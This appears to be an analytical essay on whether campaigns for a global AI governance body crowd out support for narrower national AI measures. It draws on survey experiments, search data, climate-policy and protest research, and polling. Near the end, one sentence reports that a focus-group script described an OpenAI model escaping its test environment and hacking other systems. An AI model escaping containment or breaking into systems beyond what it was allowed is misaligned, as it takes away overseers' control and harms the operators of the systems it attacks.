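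| Total attention | Global body's share | Global body | Narrower measures | Change for narrower measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no campaign | 10% | 10 | 90 | |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 | −15 |
| 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 | −7.5 |
| 120 | 25% | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| 130 | 25% | 32.5 | 97.5 | +7.5 |

Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the totals without and with the campaign, and $g_0$ and $g_1$ the global body's shares. Narrower measures break even when $(1-g_1)\,T_1 = (1-g_0)\,T_0$, so the total has to grow by

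$$\frac{T_1}{T_0} - 1 = \frac{g_1 - g_0}{1 - g_1} = \frac{0.25 - 0.10}{1 - 0.25} = 20\%.$$

The more the campaign succeeds, the more the total would have to grow. It would have to grow by 50% if the global body's share reached 40%, and by 80% if that share reached 50%.

At the break-even point, attention to the global body and total attention to AI policy have each risen by 20 units, so all of the body's extra attention has come from outside AI policy. This can happen even if the political agenda is strictly zero-sum, since the 20 units could have come from attention to the budget deficit. Critics who argue that attention is finite are right about the agenda as a whole, but to conclude that the campaign crowds out narrower AI proposals, they must also assume that it draws on people who would otherwise have attended to those proposals.

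$T_0$ is the total attention there would be this year without the campaign, which may differ from last year's total. Suppose narrower measures got 90 units last year and 97.5 this year, during the campaign. Suppose also that a new chatbot would have raised the total to 125 this year even without the campaign, with the global body still at 10%. Narrower measures would then have got 112.5 units, so the campaign reduced their attention by 15 units even though it rose from last year. A rise in news coverage therefore doesn't show whether the campaign helped or hurt them.

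Attention also fades. Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then gives way to boredom. Gupta (2015) summarises the stages as alarm and enthusiasm, then recognition of what a solution would cost, and eventually replacement by other problems. Suppose total attention rises from 100 units to 130 for one year and then returns to 100, while the global body's share rises from 10% to 25% and stays there. Compared with their starting level, narrower measures gain 7.5 units in the first year and lose 15 in every later year, so the gain is gone halfway through the second. If the global body's share also returns to 10% after the first year, they keep the gain. A short campaign that ends when public interest falls is therefore safer for narrower measures than one that continues to take a quarter of the attention for years afterwards.

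Whether a campaign increases total attention to AI policy may depend on its message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that communication centred on extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation. It attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to the lack of any link between extinction and their own lives. According to the paper, concern rises when the subject is closer to people's lives, such as losing a job. If this is right, a treaty campaign centred on extinction may bring little new attention to AI policy. It may also fail to increase the share of attention that goes to the global body, in which case it does little harm to narrower measures.

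The model treats narrower measures as one block, but a campaign can help some and hurt others. In the last row of the table, a chip registry might go from 10 units to 30 while everything else falls from 80 to 67.5. Whether that is a net loss depends on how much each measure matters. Price (2024) argued in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Someone could cite this argument to support putting extreme risks first, but Price wanted regulators to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, partly because he expected specialising in one to be inefficient.

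More attention can also hurt a measure. According to Leicht, the EU's AI Act nearly failed because heads of government took an interest in it. So a technical standard might benefit if politicians were busy with a global agency.

### Worry and attention

Psychologists have a related hypothesis, the "finite pool of worry", that people can sustain only a limited amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for others. Hilgartner and Bosk had a similar idea. According to Zhu, they distinguished concern about problems that affect a person directly from "surplus compassion" for other people's problems, and thought people might have little of this compassion left after dealing with their own problems.

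Worry is different from attention. Gupta points out that someone may believe global warming is harmful but spend little time thinking about or discussing it. An editor can't print two lead stories in the same space, but a reader can become more worried about two dangers at once. For example, learning that AI might escape human control could make a person more suspicious of the AI that screens job applications.

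If a survey asks people to rate each danger from 1 to 10, they can give every danger a 10. Researchers can use such ratings to test whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another, but not whether the dangers compete for time, because a high rating for one doesn't reduce the time available for the others. To study competition for attention, researchers have to count something limited, such as front-page stories, committee hearings or answers to a survey question that lets people choose only one danger.

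### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on the distraction hypothesis comes from participants' ratings in three online survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. They preregistered all 69 of their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

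Each study had three main treatment groups and a control group that read no headlines. Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate dangers, and the third about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

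Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. Not every study used all three measures.

The existential headlines did make people see AI as more capable of causing existential risk. Ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, and both increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise of 0.31 did not remain significant.

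The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines will lower the ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report the following effects, with corrected P values. Researchers conventionally treat a P value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
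| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is significant. The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. On its own, this would be decent evidence for distraction, but Study 3, which was run partly to check the result with a larger sample, found a slightly positive effect that was far from significant. Study 3 differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and in asking each person about every harm on the list rather than one chosen at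 random.

The null results do not rule out a small effect. For impact in Study 3, the published coefficient and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is therefore unlikely among people like those in Study 3, but a fall of 0.1 is quite possible.

In Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This was true in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction. Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

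These experiments are good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, at least over the few minutes a survey takes, but much weaker evidence about attention. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may displace one about biased hiring software. The experiments did not test this kind of displacement, because the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to a test of competition because only one risk can be ranked first, but the article's main text does not report those results.

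Study 2 also measured support for AI governance and policies, which is more relevant here because a person might stay worried about bias while losing interest in a law against it. The main text doesn't report those results, so the published coefficients cover concern about harms but not support for any narrower policy.

### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

A survey experiment also can't show what happened when extinction became a public subject in the spring of 2023. That spring, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) bases much of its reply to the distraction hypothesis on Grunewald's December 2023 analysis, which was an early attempt to examine data on a claim that both sides had mostly just asserted.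 Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the camp that worries about extinction. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter.

Grunewald's most ambitious test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including present-day harms, organisations that work on them and five of the best-known advocates for addressing them. Ten estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk appeared to increase searches for Emily Bender, a linguist critical of the AI industry, by 0.4 standard deviations, and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. It appeared to reduce searches for copyright by 0.3.

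Grunewald named copyright as the only possible exception among the harms, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1 (95% confidence interval: −0.24 to −0.02). The effect is small, but "AI ethics" is probably the search term that best matches the critics' concerns. Copyright is a poorer indicator, as Grunewald noted, because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

All these estimates depend on a causal model. Grunewald assumed that general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk and in the other topics, and that the remaining causes are unobserved and independent. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and bias would violate the independence assumption, because it would increase searches for both and make one look like the cause of the other. Grunewald conceded that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak.

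Grunewald's model also assumes that general interest in AI can raise interest in existential risk, but that warnings about extinction can't raise general interest in AI. This rules out the growth in total attention on which the share model depends. If the warnings brought new people to the subject, and some of them then searched for algorithmic bias, holding general interest constant would hide that benefit. The method may therefore have made the warnings look worse than they were, while shared causes such as hearings may have made them look better. It is hard to say which error is larger.

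Grunewald also found that advocates who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and that three saw sudden jumps. These gains may reflect interest in the dispute more than in the harms. Journalists who report a warning about extinction often want a critic to answer it, and the coverage can make the critic famous without informing anyone about a proposed audit law.

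The grants are more persuasive evidence because they are further removed from publicity. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these may have been under consideration before spring 2023. The figures also don't show what the groups would have received otherwise.

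The evidence from policy is mixed. The White House's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but considered the executive order stronger evidence against it.

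The last comparison was with environmentalism. People who reject the distraction hypothesis sometimes say that no environmentalists complain about climate change distracting from local problems. Grunewald doubted this and thought the few environmentalists who care only about present harms do complain. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and gets far less attention than climate change. But rich countries had largely brought air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

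Swoboda and colleagues cite California's 2024 legislation as evidence that politicians can consider extreme risks without neglecting immediate ones. That year, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that attention to extreme risks did not stop Newsom from acting on present harms. It doesn't show whether legislators would have passed more bills on present harms if they had spent no time on the one he vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be "some" distraction, and mention that people who worry about existential risk may see little use in removing bias from training data.

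### From risks to institutions

This evidence concerns which risks people hear about, not which institution advocates demand, so it applies only partly to crowding out. One finding carries over reasonably well. If headlines about human extinction don't make people less concerned about biased software, news of a proposed inspection agency, which is much less frightening, probably won't either. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that treaty campaigns use up the public's capacity to worry about AI.

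Proposals may compete in a way that risks do not, however. Hearing about one risk gives no reason to think another has gone away. But an international agency and a national law are both ways of dealing with AI, so a voter who hears that the United Nations is working on an agency may conclude that somebody is handling the problem and stop following the national law. Hoes and Gilardi could not have detected this effect because their headlines varied only the risks and benefits of AI. Experiments on support for rival policies come closer to testing it, but they usually measure approval rather than attention.

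Findings about citizens also may not apply to officials. A minister with one hour for AI has to leave some issues out, whereas a survey participant can be concerned about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

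Officials' agendas depend on how hard they look for problems, as well as on how much time they have. *The Politics of Information*, a later book by the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, describes a "paradox of search" (Comparative Agendas Project, "Baumgartner and Jones' newest book"). Legislators won't find problems unless they look for them, but a thorough search will almost certainly turn up new ones, each of which may lead to a new programme. A parliamentary inquiry into a global AI agency might therefore hear from witnesses about unreported incidents and untested models, and recommend domestic laws that nobody had asked it to consider.

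The paradox of search and the serial shift could both be true at different stages. While committees are still gathering evidence, a campaign for a global body may draw their attention to narrower measures. Once proposals reach a head of government who can take up only one or two AI measures that year, a global body and a national law are more likely to compete. If so, crowding out would be most common near the end of the process, and polls of the general public would not detect it.

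Researchers can survey officials about AI governance. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. But opinions collected in two years can't show whether attention to one proposal displaced attention to another. Committee calendars and ministers' published diaries would be more useful, because they record how officials divided their limited time. A researcher could compare parliaments that treaty campaigners had lobbied heavily with similar ones they had not yet reached, and count the hearings each held on narrower AI bills.

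## How a sweeping proposal changes support for a smaller one

A measure can stay on the agenda and still lose supporters. One reason is substitution, where a person who expects a UN agency to deal with AI sees less need for a national law on incident reporting. But the agency proposal may also increase the same person's support for the law through contrast, by making it seem mild when they had previously thought it drastic.

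Researchers have tested both effects, mostly on climate policy.

### A carbon tax and a nudge

In 2017 and 2018, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities ran six experiments on whether a small policy reduces support for a large one. In most of them, the large policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The small one was a nudge, a policy that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. Under it, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan by default but let them opt out.

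In Study 1A, 201 Americans read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could choose the tax or nothing, and 70.3% chose the tax. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55.0% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. This second group could have supported both policies, just as the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could worry about every danger at once, but many apparently thought the nudge made the tax unnecessary. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 29 points. A larger repeat found a fall from 71.9% to 63.4%, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

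Study 2 tested whether people simply dislike choosing two policies at once. The researchers described the tax as more painful this time, so it started with less support. Support fell from 45.1% to 26.0% when the green-energy nudge was available, but stayed at about 44% when the nudge concerned retirement savings instead. So the substitution occurred only between policies for the same problem. An AI agency and a national AI law also address the same problem, which is a reason to expect them to compete, although it was also a reason to expect them to share attention.

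In Study 3A, participants decided on one policy at a time. Support for the tax was 60.9% among those who decided on it first and 42.5% among those who had already decided on the nudge. Support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, was lower by a similar amount among those who had already decided on a nudge for retirement saving.

Expertise didn't prevent the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76.3% when the tax came first and 59.0% when the nudge came first.

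A short correction did prevent the drop in support for the tax. In Study 4, 69.5% of participants supported the tax when it came first and 60.4% when the nudge came first, a difference that again narrowly missed significance. When participants read before deciding on the nudge that it would do very little to reduce emissions, 71.5% went on to support the tax. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

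In all these results, the small measure crowds out the large one. Critics of a global AI body claim the reverse, that the large proposal crowds out smaller ones. The same experiments can test for this effect because some participants decided on the large policy before they reached the small one.

| Study | Small measure | Large measure | Support for the small measure when it came first | Support when the large measure came first | Difference |
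|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | Green-energy nudge | Carbon tax | 84.06% | 86.63% | +2.57 |
| 3A | Retirement nudge | Social Security expansion | 72.50% | 77.11% | +4.61 |
| 4 | Green-energy nudge | Carbon tax | 81.87% | 77.66% | −4.21 |

None of the three differences is statistically significant, and two are positive. The policy graduates showed no loss of support for the nudges either. But each group had only about 200 people, so the first row is compatible with a fall of about 4 points and the last with a fall of about 12. The choices were also hypothetical and made within a few minutes. The results are decent evidence that a demanding policy does not greatly reduce support for an easy one, but they can't rule out a modest loss.

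### Which measure feels easy

These results don't rule out a global AI body displacing a national law, because the researchers did not attribute them to the size of the policies. They argued that the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with the problem without much sacrifice. Participants expected the nudge to hurt them less than the tax and generally thought it at least as effective.

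A global agency could give the same hope. A national audit law has visible drawbacks, since companies have to pay auditors and may release products later. A voter who reads a two-sentence description of an agency in Geneva may think it would cost them nothing. If so, the agency corresponds to the nudge and the national law to the tax, even though the agency is the far larger project. The critics' claim then depends on which of the two proposals seems painless.

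Climate research offers a possible parallel in geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, for example by injecting cooling particles into the atmosphere. Like an overarching AI institution, it is a sweeping proposal, and it asks little of ordinary voters. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reports that scientists worry people who learn about geoengineering will lose interest in cutting emissions. She also reports that telling people geoengineering alone can't solve climate change reduces or removes this effect, which is close to the remedy in Study 4. Advocates of an AI agency could do the same by adding a sentence saying that the agency would take years to set up and that countries need their own laws in any case.

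American voters do seem to see drawbacks in international AI standards, though. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% were opposed. A domestic bill requiring safety tests before release had more support, with 71% in favour and 13% against. Both questions included arguments from opponents. For the international standards, the arguments were that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions. Voters who hear such arguments are unlikely to think a global agency has no drawbacks, but voters who have only seen a headline about one might.

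Raimi also gives reasons to expect less substitution in general. She describes crowding-out effects as avoidable and often small. She cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in which asking people to do one thing for the environment made them much more willing to do a second if the two were very similar, such as buying efficient light bulbs and efficient appliances. Results were worse when the actions were dissimilar. For example, promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund.

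This is hard to reconcile with Study 2, in which the related nudge reduced support and the unrelated one did not. Part of the explanation may be that, as Raimi points out, most research on similarity compares one personal action with another rather than with a policy. A new government programme might make people think somebody else is now handling the problem, while buying a light bulb doesn't.

Raimi reports that appeals to save energy for the environment's sake can increase support for environmental policy, while appeals to save money can reduce that support or leave it unchanged. She recommends presenting small steps as parts of a larger goal. If this carries over to AI, a campaign that presents a national incident-reporting law as the first stage of an international system should do less harm to support for that law than a campaign that dismisses national rules as useless without a treaty.

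### Banning data centres

One result from the same survey looks like substitution between AI policies. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of respondents support banning new data centres in their community when the alternative is data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% do when the alternative is data centres with "AI guardrails". The institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules.

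Each question offered two policies and a "not sure" option. The survey also included three similar questions about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's.

| Subject and choice | Ban | Guardrails | No AI-specific rules | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centres: ban or no rules | 57% | | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centres: ban or guardrails | 38% | 47% | | 15% |
| Local data centres: guardrails or no rules | | 73% | 6% | 20% |
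| More powerful AI: ban or no rules | 63% | | 17% | 19% |
| More powerful AI: ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | | 13% |
| More powerful AI: guardrails or no rules | | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for a ban on data centres falls 19 points when guardrails replace the unregulated option. Support for guardrails falls further, by 26 points (from 73% to 47%), when the ban replaces the unregulated option. Someone could therefore use the same table to argue that talk of a ban crowds out guardrails.

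Neither number is evidence that anybody thought worse of a policy. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 like guardrails best, then a ban, then no rules. Another 20 prefer the ban, then guardrails, then no rules, and the last 20 prefer no rules, then guardrails, then the ban. If the choice is between a ban and no rules, 80 people choose the ban, but if it is between a ban and guardrails, only 20 do. Support for the ban is 60 percentage points lower in the second question, although everyone's preferences are the same. The carbon tax experiments avoided part of this problem because people could choose both policies, which the institute's questions didn't allow.

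It is also unclear which option is the sweeping one. The ban is drastic but applies only to the respondent's own community. The guardrails would apply to AI systems in general and cover most of an AI policy platform, including safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for displaced workers. The order of the options also changed, with the ban second in the first question and first in the other. The published results don't show separate random groups for these questions, so the same people probably answered all of them in turn.

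The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran the survey itself, and describes its work as independent research and polling to inform policymakers, the media and the public. Its press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates the result by saying that a data centre gets majority support once guardrails are attached. A data centre with guardrails got 47% against a ban, which was more than the ban got but less than a majority.

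Other polls give conflicting evidence about what drives opposition to data centres. Axios' *Data centers are a proxy* (2026) reported on polling by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, in which only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data centre. Axios took this as a sign of broader anger about AI, which fits the institute's interpretation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that opposition had risen from 49% to 61% since the spring, while views on AI regulation had hardly changed. If opposition to data centres were mainly a demand for AI rules, support for regulation should have risen too.

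### Looking moderate by comparison

Some activists propose things they don't expect to win, hoping to make their real demand look moderate. In six survey experiments on American politics, voters who saw a proposal far outside the mainstream judged mainstream policies on the same side of the debate to be closer to the centre, and supported them more.

As an illustration, AI policies could be rated for strictness from 0, for no rules, to 10, for a treaty that bans superintelligence. A voter who has only heard of policies between 0 and 5 will see an audit law at 4 as near the extreme, since it lies 80% of the way along that range. Once the voter hears of the treaty, the same law is only 40% of the way along and looks like a compromise.

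Whether a global agency and a national audit law are on the same side depends on how voters sort policies. They are on the same side if voters sort by how much a policy restricts companies. Voters who sort by who makes the decisions may instead see the national law as the patriotic alternative to a UN agency, which could help the law even more. But opponents can also present the law as the first step towards the agency. Voters may then judge the two together, so that dislike of the agency spreads to the law. Psychologists call this assimilation, the opposite of contrast.

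### Radical demands and radical tactics

Research on radical flanks applies these ideas to social movements. A radical flank is a group whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of others in the same movement. Extreme demands and extreme methods usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which affects the public. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated them in two online experiments with 2,772 participants.

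Participants first read about one group, whose demands and tactics varied, and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. It either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and throwing animal blood on delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and building heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

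The table shows average support for the second, moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| What participants read about the first group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful methods | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical demand, peaceful methods | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate demand, radical methods | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demand, radical methods | 5.17 | 72.80 |

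Averaged over both kinds of demand, radical methods raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both effects are statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. They made people identify more with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment, but not in the climate experiment.

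The first two rows of the table matter most for AI because ControlAI emails lawmakers and the Red Lines campaign collected signatures, so anything radical about such campaigns is in their demands, not their methods. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher after a radical demand made peacefully than after a moderate demand, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the 95% confidence interval in the climate experiment runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5.5. This is weak evidence for some campaigners' claim that calling for a treaty makes audit laws more popular, and weaker evidence still for the critics' claim that it makes them less popular.

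The radical groups themselves did badly. Participants' support for the animal rights group averaged 2.53 when it had the radical demand and 4.46 when it did not. An organisation that takes up a sweeping demand may therefore lose supporters while the moderate groups around it lose none. This is a problem for organisations that ask for both a global body and narrower rules, as many do, because they have no separate moderate group to benefit from the contrast.

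Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may favour contrast because participants read about the second group moments after the first. With more time in between, participants' impressions of the two groups might have merged.

### Protest and its backlash

Researchers looked for the effect outside a survey experiment when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an early account of the same survey, reports P values of 0.004 for the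 rise in support and 0.007 for a similar rise in identification with the group, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The survey had no comparison group that missed the protest, and other news that fortnight could have affected both awareness and support. The survey also isn't fully independent of the earlier experiments, since Simpson worked on both.

The largest experiment on the subject found the opposite. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes a preregistered study in which 8,001 French citizens read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The falls were larger for more extreme protests, and support for a moderate climate group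 did not rise.

The fall in support for policies matters most here, because crowding out concerns measures rather than organisations. A law can lose support even while the respectable group that campaigns for it becomes more popular. Simpson and colleagues had found in their second experiment that radical methods did not reduce support for climate policies. Nylund and colleagues found that extreme protests put people off the activists, but no evidence that they reduced support for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Their samples of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain were much smaller than the French one and could easily have missed a small effect.

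Some of the disagreement may come from how the moderates behave. The preprint *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, in which a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed them.

The effect also depends on the audience. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment on a British university's cuts to sustainable catering and another on fracking in the United States. In the first, the radicals increased support for the moderates. In the second, the radicals lost support, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the methods. In six earlier experiments on what Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff call the "activist's dilemma", extreme protest made people identify less with causes as different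 as animal rights and opposition to abortion, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed this research in 2025. They found both positive and negative effects and considered negative ones more likely when the radicals use violence, according to *Study of the month* on Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg blog. According to the same post, the moderates can benefit even if the public doesn't like the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and don't think the radicals have crossed a moral line.

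Nearly all of this research varies what protesters do rather than what they demand. People could find a demand for an AI treaty morally or politically unacceptable in itself, for instance if they thought it would hand their country's security to a foreign body, but experiments on roadblocks can't test this.

### Pause campaigns and moderate rules

Campaigners for AI regulation argue about the same two effects. Those who want to demand a pause in AI development expect the demand to make testing and reporting rules look moderate. Those who prefer to ask only for such rules expect it to make officials see everyone who worries about AI as an enemy of the industry. This is part of the disagreement between Alfour's critics, who told ControlAI to work on "current issues", and Segerie, who saw no reason to settle for a weak bill. The experiments on animal rights and climate groups support neither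 prediction very well, since a radical demand made no clear difference to the moderates.

Researchers could adapt the designs above to test this directly for AI. One group would read only about a proposed audit law. A second would first read about a campaign for a global AI agency, and a third would first read about a global agency for an unrelated problem, such as fisheries. Participants could support both proposals, either or neither. They would also rate how extreme and how necessary the law seemed, because contrast could make it seem less extreme while substitution made it seem less necessary, leaving total support unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 65%, each group would need about 1,400 people, seven times as many as in most of the carbon tax comparisons.

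Message tests offer some weaker evidence about how voters combine large and small concerns. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, where conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions while listening to a script. The script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six specific rules, including government testing, incident reporting, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on AI chips.

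Participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is evidence against the view that the public must believe in the largest risks before it will back modest rules. It also suggests that people who reject the sweeping narrative can still support the narrow measures, at least when one message presents both.

To convey the catastrophic risks, the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. These persuaded liberals more than conservatives. The second script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports that this change had a sizable effect, and that risks that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible. Conservatives also reacted better to specific rules than to the idea of "more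 regulation".

Engagious reports no percentages, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. Its focus groups therefore can't measure an effect, but they show which arguments are worth testing in a proper experiment.

Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement would address their main objection to American rules, so campaigning for one might make them more willing to accept a domestic law. But the campaign might equally lead them to insist that the international agreement come first.

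## Governments that wait for a comprehensive agreement

Governments may also wait for an international agreement before making national rules. A minister who has time for AI and public support for an incident-reporting law can still put the law off because a global deal might soon replace it. If a campaign for a global body makes ministers expect such a deal, it could delay national rules even when attention to them and support for them stay the same.

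Most of the evidence comes from climate policy, because governments have been negotiating global climate agreements for more than thirty years while also deciding what to do at home.

### Ostrom's argument against waiting

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) argued against waiting for a global climate agreement. After decades of failed talks, she wrote, further waiting might leave too little time to prevent disaster. It would also keep governments from learning which policies work, because they learn this by trying many policies in different places. She favored a "polycentric" approach, in which authorities at many levels act on the same problem.

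She was arguing against a standard theory of collective action. Everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they help to protect it, so according to the theory nobody will cut emissions until an outside authority makes them. Since the world has no such authority, many analysts concluded that they had to design one first.

Ostrom replied that the theory fits the evidence badly. She and two colleagues had reviewed case studies, field comparisons and laboratory experiments on shared natural resources, and found that a surprising number of people cooperate without being forced to. They do so mainly where they can talk to one another, know who has promised what and check whether others keep their promises. She admitted that cooperation is much easier with a small shared resource than with the atmosphere.

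She also pointed out that cutting emissions often brings local benefits. Insulation saves a family money, and measures against air pollution can also reduce greenhouse gases. A study of 51 American metropolitan areas attributed about a third of a year of added life expectancy to lower fine-particle pollution. Such gains give a city a reason to act whatever happens at the talks.

One of her examples comes close to crowding out. A campaign to get cities to control their emissions had struggled, partly because people had so often described climate change as a global issue that local politicians couldn't see what they could do about it. The global framing discouraged local action, even if nobody was counting on a treaty.

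But most of her examples are of governments that did not wait. California passed a law in 2006 to cut its emissions by 25% by 2020, and ten north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states planned to cut emissions from power generation by 10% by 2018, although the United States had never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The treaty partly prompted other examples. The European Union set up its emissions trading scheme, which covered about 10,000 industrial plants, to meet its Kyoto target more cheaply, and a group of large cities pledged to match or beat the Kyoto standards. So the treaty encouraged, or "crowded in", some regional and local action, while other governments acted without it.

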